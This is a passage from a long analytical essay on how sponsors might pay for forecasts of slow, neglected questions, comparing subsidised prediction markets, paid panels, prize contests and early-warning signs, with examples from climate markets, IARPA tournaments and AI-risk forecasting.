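| $10,000 | 50.6% | $189 | $36 |

A hundredfold increase in the subsidy raises the trader's expected gain only twelvefold and leaves the price further from what she believes. A large subsidy therefore needs traders with a lot of money, or many traders with a little. Neglected questions may have neither, since the people who know most about them are often academics. Karimi and Dimitrov's *Risk Bias in Market Scoring Rules* studies how risk-averse and risk-seeking traders bias prices like these.

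Dimitrov, Sami and Epelman (2015), in *Subsidized Prediction Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Agents*, designed a mechanism that removes the bias. It includes an element of chance, and each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, whatever her attitude to risk. But the expected rewards, relative to the value of each person's information, shrink exponentially as more people take part. The paper also proves that any mechanism with the same desirable properties must sometimes have this fault.

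### Other ways to spend the money

Mowshowitz would spend first on meeting the conditions in his list, and compensate people for their wait if a question never resolves. He would also waive every fee, because he thinks people hate fees more than they like subsidies. Even small fees matter to a trader. Kalshi earned slightly over a cent per dollar on sport in 2025, and at that rate the fee on a $322 stake would take more than a tenth of the $29 gain.

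Exchanges can also pay people who keep offers standing in the order book. Kalshi runs one programme for designated market makers, who accept obligations to quote prices, and another that rewards displayed orders from other traders too. Unlike profits from trading with Hanson's market maker, these payments arrive while the trader waits, so they could in principle make a slow question worth quoting. But $1,000 spread over five years comes to 55 cents a day. The payment also goes to whoever posts offers, whether or not they know anything about the subject, so a person could collect it for years by quoting around 50% and withdrawing when news arrived.

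Paying for trades is worse because people can collect the subsidy by trading with themselves. A sponsor who offers one cent for each dollar traded will pay $100 to somebody who passes the same $1,000 between two accounts ten times. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets over four weeks and found that accounts trading with themselves made up 1% of volume in the median market and 22% in one market. Both figures are minimums, because the method misses people who use several accounts. Hanson's market maker removes this incentive. A trader who buys 585 contracts for $322 and immediately sells them back gets $322, so trading in circles earns nothing and costs the sponsor nothing.

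Free starting stakes deal with both waiting and risk better than any of these. A trader who receives credits that she can spend only on the platform gives up no interest by holding them for five years, though she may still dislike waiting for her winnings, and credits tied up in a slow question can't earn anything on a fast one. Since nobody pays to enter, free stakes also avoid most gambling law. But one person might open many accounts. Somebody with two could bet everything on "yes" in one and on "no" in the other, and would be sure to win in one of them without knowing anything. Sponsors have mostly dealt with this by inviting people they can identify.

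Advertising comes last on Mowshowitz's list, but it may deserve a higher place. An employee of Manifold, the play-money site, wrote that subsidies hadn't raised activity unless they made a question one of the best trading opportunities available, and that paying for views had been a much more effective way to get information. The employee gave no figures, and play money may attract people differently. Still, the claim is plausible, because traders look for the largest gain on the site, and an extra $29 on a question about vaccine supply is unlikely to be it. If so, a sponsor with $10,000 would do better to put all of it into one question than to spread it over ten.

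### Climate markets

Mark Roulston, a planetary scientist who spent a decade at the investment firm Winton, has run the longest series of subsidised markets on a neglected subject. He chose climate partly because earlier unsubsidised markets had failed. According to CRUCIAL (2022), the university project that Roulston helps to run, a 2011 market on global temperature at the Intrade exchange drew so little trading that it was difficult to infer probabilities from the prices.

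Winton paid for the first trial in 2018. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2024) describes its six markets, one for each month from April to September, on the average daily high temperature and total rainfall in the United Kingdom. Roulston and Kaivanto divided the possible results into 5,207 combinations, each covering 0.2°C and 5 mm of rain, to test whether the method could later handle temperature and greenhouse gas levels together. Each of the 24 teams, all from British universities, received 1,000 free credits to use in any of the six markets. With b at 500, the market maker could lose at most 4,279 credits per market, or 25,674 over the six, slightly more than the 24,000 credits the teams started with.

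If all 5,207 outcomes had opened at the same price, the first traders would have rushed to buy the obviously underpriced ones, so Roulston and Kaivanto let bids in a week-long auction set the opening prices. The teams also seem to have coped with the number of outcomes. Prices for June linked hot weather with dry weather, as is typical of British summers, though nobody had built that link into the market maker.

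Since then the project has run markets on El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather worldwide, and on hurricanes and wheat yields. *Can expert prediction markets forecast climate-related risks?* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2024) examined 24 markets with horizons of 2 to 12 months and found prices consistent with good calibration, but the sample is too small to show much. If a forecast's middle range should contain the result half the time, it could contain it in anywhere from about 8 to 16 of 24 independent markets by luck alone. These markets also weren't independent, since six covered the same spring and summer. Even a reasonable forecast can be far from the result. The 2020 hurricane market opened at the end of August, after two hurricanes, and immediately pointed to nine for the season. The historical average was six, and the final count was 13.

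The cost of these markets is modest. Lancaster University, which now hosts the project, put up a reward fund of £20,000 for the 2024 Atlantic hurricane market, with free entry by invitation. This excludes staff time and software that Winton had developed and its owners donated, according to Lancaster University's *Climate risk forecasting takes step forward with support from French re-insurance giant*. About 60% of the teams came from universities and 40% from companies. *Tracking evolving views of the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season* (Roulston, Kaivanto and Toumi, 2025) explains why a running price was useful that year. Forecasters had expected one of the most active seasons in history, but late August and early September were quiet. Later storms bore out the original expectations. An insurer relying on a single forecast published in May could not have seen how far experts had changed their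 minds in the meantime.

The charitable foundation of SCOR, a French reinsurer, now supports the work, including a market on Pacific temperatures up to 18 months ahead. Lancaster University's *Researchers to use the power of markets* lists participants from ten universities and a weather forecasting company. They pay nothing to enter and earn money according to how much they improve the joint forecast. SCOR's chief economist told Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, that SCOR pays for the market because it draws on many researchers more efficiently than hiring dozens of them would. Roulston and Kaivanto report in *A market mechanism for synthesizing predictions of physical climate risks* (2026) that the longest horizon so far is 18 months and that longer markets are planned, so nobody has yet tested the method at the horizons where waiting matters most.

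### What the winners were good at

The prizes in the 2018 contest may have partly rewarded trading speed rather than forecasting, judging by Carrier Management's account. Andrew McRae, an Oxford researcher who entered alone, beat 23 other teams, including one made up of about half a dozen colleagues with what he assumed was a better model. He wrote programs to trade faster than the others and bet on underpriced outcomes rather than the most likely ones. Buying underpriced outcomes corrects the market's prices, but being first to trade on news that everyone is about to see adds little to a forecast for September.

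The form of the prize matters too. Some early markets were tournaments that paid fixed prizes to the teams that finished with the most credits. A team in fifth place might then gamble to reach third, even if it expected to lose credits on average. Other markets used a lottery in which a team's chance of winning cash was proportional to its credits. This removes the incentive to gamble and most of the effect of risk aversion, because each extra credit adds the same chance of winning. But some people won't spend months on a forecast for only a chance of winning cash. CRUCIAL has proposed replacing both systems with credits that represent shares of a trust fund, to which users of the forecasts contribute every quarter.

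Markets on research have used similar prizes on a smaller scale. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* describes a 2014 market in which chemists at British universities each received 10,000 points, worth £30, to bet for two weeks on how an official review would rate their departments. Several projects have asked researchers which published findings would hold up when somebody repeated the study. In one of them, reported in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, participants also answered a survey in batches of ten claims. The best four participants in each batch won $80, $40, $20 and $20, or $16 per claim in total. The organisers could pay before the studies were repeated because they estimated each person's accuracy from everybody else's answers.

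Running both a survey and a market on the same questions shows what the trading adds. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* describes a project that ran a week-long survey in August 2019, then a week-long market with the same wording. Roulston and Kaivanto cite research in which such markets predicted the results of repeated studies better than surveys did. But these questions are easier than asking about a pandemic in ten years, because they have small groups of willing experts and draw on information that already exists.

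Brodey's grant is closer to what a donor interested in AI or nuclear risk might fund. He raised $8,000 to run an automated market maker on Polymarket, on questions such as whether Iran would test a nuclear weapon by 2024. He chose such questions because people wouldn't bet on a nuclear war they didn't expect to survive. Manifund, the site that hosted the grant, lists the project as complete but gives no figures for trading or accuracy.

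### Whether liquidity makes prices accurate

A subsidy could attract trades without improving the forecast. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), the finance professor Paul Tetlock tested whether contracts that were easier to trade gave better forecasts on TradeSports, an exchange where people bet on games and on daily movements in share indices. He used prices and offers recorded about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006, and measured liquidity by the gap between buying and selling prices, the number of contracts on offer, and trading volume. The more liquid contracts were no better calibrated, and their prices were worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

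He suggests that many people who post offers don't realise that others know more. Offers accepted while news was arriving lost money on average. While such offers stand, informed traders can buy a lot without moving the price, so the price reacts slowly. An exchange that pays people to post more offers might make this worse.

The result is less discouraging for neglected questions than it sounds. Tetlock studied one-day contracts on widely followed subjects and excluded any with less than $100 of trading or a bid-ask gap of more than ten cents on the dollar, so he was comparing busy markets with busier ones. A market with no traders has no useful price, and his data can't show what the first $1,000 of subsidy does there. For longer markets the evidence points the other way, since Schwarz found that among those lasting at least 90 days, the ones with more trading were more accurate.

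This question is still open, even though newer exchanges have started paying for liquidity in some markets and not others, which should have provided enough evidence to settle it. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) sets out how to study it. A study would need to separate the effects of official market makers, rewards for displayed orders and automated trading, and check who benefits. A smaller gap between buying and selling prices might help fast traders and leave slower ones worse off when news breaks. Dalen's numbers come from 320 invented markets, so they reflect his assumptions, as he says, and are not evidence of whether rewards work.

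An accurate market price may not be worth subsidising if a cheaper method forecasts as well. Weather is a useful comparison because people trade on it without a sponsor and public forecasts are free. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket prices were more accurate than every individual public forecast. Their lead over a bias-corrected combination of those forecasts was much smaller. A sponsor of a climate market might likewise get most of the benefit by collecting and averaging the teams' forecasts, and the published results from Roulston's markets don't rule this out.

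### A trial with random subsidies

A sponsor or an exchange could test what a subsidy buys by writing several hundred neglected questions to one standard and choosing at random which ones to subsidise. A third might get nothing, a third Hanson's market maker with $1,000 at risk, and a third the same amount spent on advertising. Within each group, some questions should settle in three months, some in a year and some in five years, with half paying interest on stakes. A few forecasters should also answer every question in a short survey, so that the sponsor can compare the market price with a cheap alternative.

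The trial would need about 440 subsidised questions to detect an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score, which is about the difference between a good forecaster and a slightly better one. This assumes that the gap between the price's score and the survey's typically varies by 0.15 from question to question. At $1,000 per question, the sponsor could lose at most $440,000, and the expected loss would be much lower if the opening prices were reasonable. The maximum loss is large for one experiment, but less than Open Philanthropy's $550,000 grant for forecasting software.

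The sponsor could get a first useful result after one month by counting how many different people had traded each question. If the calculation about waiting is right, five-year questions that pay no interest on traders' money should draw almost nobody unless their opening price was plainly wrong, and raising the subsidy tenfold on a random half of them should make little difference.

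## Whether paid forecasters and tournaments do better on slow questions

A sponsor who expects nobody to trade on a five-year question can pay people to answer it instead of running a market. The wait then matters much less. With Hanson's market maker, a trader with $322 at stake would lose more interest over five years than the $29 she could expect to gain. If a sponsor instead promised a forecaster a bonus worth $29 on average, paid in five years, she would value it at about $24 today with savings at 4%. She has staked nothing, so the wait can't leave her with a loss.

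The sponsor also picks the questions, so a dull one gets as many answers as an exciting one. Asking about a rare event costs no more than asking about an even contest, because writing 1% instead of 4% takes a forecaster no longer than writing 40% instead of 60%. The health ministry, by contrast, needed $4.9 million in reserve to run a market on its pandemic question. Forecasters can give their reasons, while traders have a strong incentive to keep theirs private. A sponsor can also recruit virologists or retired diplomats who would never open an account on an exchange.

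The drawback of a flat fee is that forecasters earn as much for a guess as for a week of research. The main reason to think they will forecast well anyway is a series of tournaments run by IARPA.

### What the IARPA tournaments found

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA had teams of researchers compete to forecast world events. The agency wrote nearly 500 questions on subjects such as elections, wars and treaties, and compared the teams' daily probabilities with the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts. One team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and gave them little more than a gift voucher worth about $250 a year. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) reported in *Superforecasting* that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and by 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

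After each year the project put the most accurate 2% or so into teams and called them superforecasters. Luck must have helped some of them, but about 70% stayed among the best the following year. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites an error score of 0.146 for pooled forecasts from superforecasters, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for those from regular forecasters.

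The project also assigned volunteers at random to different ways of working. Teams consistently beat individuals, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by teams of superforecasters, so it has a reason to stress this result, but the trials were academic research. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports another of the trials, in which more than 2,400 volunteers either traded in a play-money market or entered probabilities directly, on 261 events over two years. Market prices beat the plain average of the entered probabilities. But the teams' probabilities beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the averages for systematic error. The advantage was largest early in long questions.

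That is the best direct evidence for asking people instead of running a market. But nearly all the forecasts in these tournaments looked between one month and one year ahead, and IARPA needed questions that would settle cleanly by a set date. The tournaments therefore can't show how well the same people would forecast AI regulation in 2035.

### Why accuracy is expensive to reward

Instead of relying on volunteers, a sponsor could pay each forecaster according to her Brier score, which rewards honest reporting. But research improves the score very little. Suppose again that $200 of work would show whether an event's true chance is 60% or 40%. A forecaster who skipped the work would answer 50% and expect a score of 0.25, while one who did it would expect 0.24. To make the work worthwhile, the sponsor has to pay $200 for each hundredth of a point of improvement, or $20,000 for a whole point.

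If she then reported 60% and the event didn't happen, her score would be 0.36, which is 0.11 worse than if she had done nothing, and she would owe the sponsor $2,200. Few people would sign up for that. To guarantee that nobody ever owes anything, the sponsor has to cover someone who answers 100% and is wrong, so every payment must rise by $15,000. The forecaster would then receive $15,200 on average for $200 of research.

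Sponsors tend to offer prizes to the best forecasters because prizes cost far less and attract more attention, but prizes also change what forecasters report.

### How prizes distort forecasts

Suppose eleven people answer a single question, the best score wins the prize, and ties split it. If all eleven think the chance is 60% and say so, each can expect about 9% of the prize. If one of them reports 61% instead, she has the best score whenever the event happens, so she has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize. Even reporting 59% would give her a 40% chance. The others can work this out too, and once they change their answers in response, the sponsor can no longer tell what any of them believes.

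*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results. He modelled each game and also what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This was rational, but the work he put into studying his rivals gave the organisers no information about basketball.

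Asking more questions weakens the temptation to exaggerate, since someone who does so on a hundred unrelated questions will be wrong on many of them. But slow questions about a single subject are related. If twenty questions all depend on how fast AI improves, an entrant can answer them all as if progress will be very fast, and win if it is. The damage may be limited if the sponsor only wants an average forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the plain average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than that of honest ones, though they add that better ways of combining forecasts can benefit from honest answers.

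Prizes also affect which questions people answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip hard questions even when she knows the exact probability. If her average is 0.09 and she knows that an event has a 30% chance, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, which would worsen her average. She should answer only when the chance is below 10% or above 90%. Merkle and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, studied volunteers who could choose their questions in an IARPA-style geopolitical tournament, and found that their choices carried information about ability that scores alone missed. A ranking by average score therefore partly reflects which questions people chose, and the ones they avoid may well be those a sponsor most wants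 answered.

Ranking people by their total improvement on the crowd brings them back to the hard questions but rewards copying. Someone who knows nothing can gain by entering the crowd's average on every question, because an average scores at least as well as the typical person in it. Sempere or Lawsen, one of whom ranked among the top 50 on Metaculus, thought this strategy alone could take a newcomer into the top 100 within a few months. People who copy rarely come back to update, so the crowd forecast reacts slowly to news. On a question that stays open for five years, many of the forecasts in the average could be several years old.

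The same rankings discourage forecasters from sharing their reasons, since an explanation can help a rival overtake them. Those reasons are one of the main attractions of asking people directly. Most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public site, came with no comment, and Sempere and Lawsen suggest that competition may be the cause. The problem is worse in markets, where traders can also gain by misleading one another. On PredictIt, an American exchange, the price of a contract on a senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 in 2017 after an apparently fake poll showed her losing to the singer Kid Rock.

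### Lotteries and track records

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner without an element of chance can make honesty strictly the best policy for everyone. A contest with a fixed rule has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest answer will always do as well as the honest one. They therefore designed a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. With n forecasters, each one's chance is

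1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the contest with eleven people, someone who reports 60% along with everyone else has a 9.1% chance of winning. If she reports 100%, her chance falls to 7.6%. Reporting 61% costs her almost nothing, but it no longer gains her anything.

The lottery removes the reason to lie, but it gives forecasters little reason to do research because skill hardly affects their chance of winning. Even a person who knew the answer in advance would win only 11.3% of the time on average. With a $10,000 prize, that knowledge would add about $220 to their expected winnings.

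A second version runs a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win. But if there are two entrants and one has a Brier score 0.02 better on average, she would win only 51% of the lotteries, and it would take about 6,800 questions to give her a 95% chance of winning overall. Comparing their average scores would identify her as the better forecaster with the same confidence after about 150 questions, if the gap between their scores typically varies by 0.15 from question to question. IARPA got through fewer than 500 questions in four years.

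Paying people for their track record is simpler. *How Can Donors Incentivize Good Predictions on Important but Unpopular Topics?* describes a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, to pay people with a history of good forecasts to make more of them. Their pay doesn't depend on giving a particular answer, so they gain nothing by exaggerating to win a single contest, and they risk losing future fees if their work is careless. The sponsor can also assign every question to every forecaster on the panel, so nobody can choose only the easy ones.

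For a question about 2035, though, a forecaster's track record has to come from questions that settled years earlier. Paying for that track record makes sense only if people who are good at short-term questions are also good at long-term ones.

### Forecasts over decades

In his early studies of experts, Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of political forecasts fell towards chance by about five years out. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) returned to some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly, which made them easier to forecast. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where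 specialists had no short-term advantage.

This suggests that a sponsor could run a cheap test by asking short versions of a question first, then pay for specialists only where they do better than generalists. The evidence covers only two subjects, and neither is much like AI, where the thing to forecast changes quickly. Still, the study is one of the few that have scored forecasts over decades.

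### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect forecasts on what might kill a large part of humanity by 2100. It recruited 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. At the minimum hours, the lowest payment came to about $42 to $56 an hour.

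In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said it had put money in escrow for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. Such bonuses don't work for 2100, so on the longest-range questions participants also earned rewards for predicting one another's answers.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median specialist in AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* acknowledges that four months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. In the comments, one participant recalled spending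 about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates. More time might not have helped. The institute later had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk spend perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger says that their views barely converged.

Paying experts to take part can attract a group that doesn't represent their field. About 500 people applied, and Karger calls the participants a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

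The wording of a question also mattered in the institute's separate survey of the public, where people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Karger demonstrated a possible remedy on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she moved to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities than the public, and a single example proves little. Still, a sponsor who pays for a forecast of a rare catastrophe can't assume that the number reflects only the forecasters' view of the risk.

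By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so that July. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

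On climate technology, however, the specialists did worse than the superforecasters. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual was less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. That is a weak result for four months of paid work, although many of the questions were about slow-moving figures or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well.

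Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about risks in 2100, which is the most awkward result for paying forecasters by track record. The most accurate forecasters didn't cluster around one view, so a sponsor can't use the scores so far to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

### The panel on AI and Todd's scoring

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about once a month. The institute announced in *Introducing LEAP* that the panel would run for three years. In early results, experts expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast it would improve. The institute corrected its first report after readers found an error in how it had treated a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgments.

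Exchanges have mostly ignored the questions the panel asks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the panel's ninth survey, lists questions about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, losses from cybercrime, and whether any of the ten largest economies will become less democratic. A panel still has to define "less democratic", but it doesn't need to attract traders. It can also repeat a question to see how views are changing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the panel did so, in its eighth survey, with a question on AI's effect on society by 2040.

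Most of the panel's long-range forecasts can't be scored yet, but its early ones on AI's abilities can. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared the panel's forecasts, and several others, with what happened. Todd writes about AI and joined the panel himself in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
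| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

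Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks treating the company heads' six-month predictions as predictions for six to 18 months would have worked well.

Todd's comparison is weaker evidence against the forecasters than a full scoring could be, because he mostly compares typical forecasts with results and doesn't compute a proper score from everyone's probabilities. He also had a stake in the result, since he had written in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AI matching human abilities by 2030. The questions are also closely related, so anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would miss most of them. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output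 so far, which might matter more to a labour ministry than FrontierMath results.

Better-informed people did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, compared with a result of 40.7%. The median was also roughly right on two tests of software and research work, but it was 12.6 points too low on a test of using computers and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. The respondents were presumably following AI closely, so it isn't clear whether they did better than the panel because of who they were or because the trend was easier to read when they made their forecasts. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so a sponsor again has no way to choose between them.

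Forecasters missed the biggest surprise even at a short horizon. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem, the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as that summer, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance of this happening during the year. Alexander calls AI an anomaly, where methods that work in every other field seem to fail.

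Paying the same people more would not fix an error that nearly all of them share, but choosing different people might. Todd considers *AI 2027*, a scenario by researchers who expected very rapid progress, one of the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly notes that the technical predictions in a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, largely held up. But the essay's political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly did not, and Nardo thinks those subjects will increasingly decide how AI turns out. Sponsors would also have had to pick these forecasters in 2021, when others with equally confident stories about AI had just as strong a claim to funding.

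### What a question costs

Published costs are patchy, and no two of them count the same things.

| Method | Cost per question | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters hired for the job | Thousands of dollars | Alexander's estimate in late 2026, with answers in weeks |
| Good Judgment | Several thousand dollars | A commenter's figure, some years old |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | About $2,000 to $10,000 | Advertised pay for 169 people, divided by 172 questions, with no staff costs |
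| Hurricane market at Lancaster University | £20,000 | Reward money for one market with many possible outcomes, without staff or software |
| Market maker in the earlier example | At most $1,000 | The sponsor's maximum loss, without fees or staff |
| Metaculus | Nothing | The price to someone whose question the site accepts |

The tournament calculation assumes that everyone received at least the minimum, but many experts dropped out, so the true figure could be lower. A smaller panel costs much less. If five people each spend three hours on a question at $60 an hour, the sponsor pays $900. Eva Vivalt found that five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd, so a panel of this size may be enough for many questions. If each person then spends an hour updating their answer every three months for five years, the sponsor pays another $6,000. In an active market, traders update the price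 at no cost to the sponsor, so a market is the better choice on questions where news arrives daily and traders are already interested.

On a five-year question, the market's lower price is misleading. If stakes earn no interest, a sponsor who offers $1,000 through the market maker may lose nothing because nobody trades, which leaves the sponsor without a forecast. The $900 panel at least provides five considered answers, though they may not be accurate. Based on the 2022 tournament, the sponsor should first pay a research assistant for an hour to extend the current trend.

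### A fairer comparison

Many of the institute's remaining questions from 2022 settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists put it at 9%. The results will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, but not whether a market would have done better, because nobody ran one alongside the tournament.

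A sponsor could learn that sooner by copying the Good Judgment Project's use of random assignment. It would recruit a few hundred people and randomly assign them to a flat-fee panel, a panel with prizes, or a market that pays interest on stakes, all with the same budget and questions. It would also record a trend forecast for every question before the start. The questions should run for one to five years and cover many subjects, since the sponsor may learn little more from fifty questions about AI tests than from five. The sponsor should score the forecasts at several dates before each question settles, because a decision-maker needs the answer early, when the Good Judgment Project's teams had their biggest advantage over the market.

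Testing whether to pay forecasters by track record needs no new money. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it is trying to identify the best forecasters on its AI panel. If it published a list of them now, left it unchanged, and scored the whole panel on the questions that settle over the next two years, sponsors could see whether past accuracy predicts accuracy on AI questions. If the listed forecasters did no better than the other panellists, there would be little reason to pay them more.

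## Whether slow questions can be written so that they can be scored sooner

Forecasters may be willing to wait until 2030 for a bonus, but many of them will die before a question about 2100 is resolved. Questions about human extinction have a further problem. Suppose an exchange offered a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out before 2100. Nobody would be alive to collect on "yes", so it is worth nothing to a buyer whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%. If the exchange paid interest on stakes, sceptics would push the price of "yes" to zero at any level of risk. If it paid none and savings earned 4%, a "no" contract certain to pay $1 in 2100 would be worth about 6 cents today, so nobody would gain by correcting a "yes" price below 94 cents. Either way, readers can't learn the risk from the price.

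Two people can get around this with a loan. The sceptic gives the believer $100 now, and the believer repays it with more than the usual interest if the world still exists on an agreed date. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to repay the loan decades later. An exchange wouldn't rely on that trust, so it would ask the believer to deposit the repayment in advance, which would leave her with no extra money to spend before the world ends.

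People can still answer the question without trading on it, but nobody can score the 2022 tournament's median answers on AI, 3% from specialists and 0.38% from superforecasters, in time for a sponsor to choose between them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the subject as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. To avoid the wait, researchers have tried looking for events in the next few years that bear on the distant outcome, and scoring forecasters against one another.

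### How much an early sign can tell

Suppose forecasters put the chance of some disaster at 10%, and think a certain warning sign would appear in 60% of the futures in which the disaster happens and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain the disaster, and the sign appears in 60 of them. It also appears in 180 of the other 900. If the sign appears, the disaster happens in 60 of 240 futures, so forecasters should raise their estimate to 25%. If it doesn't, the disaster happens in 40 of 760, so they should lower their estimate to about 5%.

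This is Bayes' rule. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two percentages. Here the old odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 3, so the new odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

Other signs are much less informative. The last column below shows how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about the disaster, measured by entropy, would be removed on average by learning whether the sign appears. A sign that removed all the uncertainty would score 100%.

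| Sign | Appears if disaster is coming | Appears otherwise | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Weak | 30% | 25% | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Dramatic but rare | 5% | 0.1% | 85% | 9.6% | 3% |

The weak sign hardly changes the estimate, whether or not it appears. The rare sign would alarm anyone who saw it, but it has less than a 1% chance of appearing, so a sponsor who pays for forecasts of it will probably learn little.

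A sponsor could use many weak signs instead, but it would take nearly 60 unrelated ones to match the useful sign, and signs on one subject are seldom unrelated. If two useful signs appear independently, the first raises the risk from 10% to 25% and the second raises it to 50%. If the second sign is really the first one measured in another way, the risk stays at 25%, and a forecaster who counts both will wrongly put it at 50%.

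The 60% and the 20% are also judgments, because nobody can look up such figures for an event that has never happened. If the sign appears in 30% of the harmless futures rather than 20%, seeing it should raise the risk only to 18%.

### Clusters of short questions

Philip Tetlock proposed asking clusters of easily settled questions that together bear on a large one. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, he and Peter Scoblic wanted to combine this with scenario planning, in which planners describe several possible futures and prepare for each. The short questions would give early indications of which future was coming.

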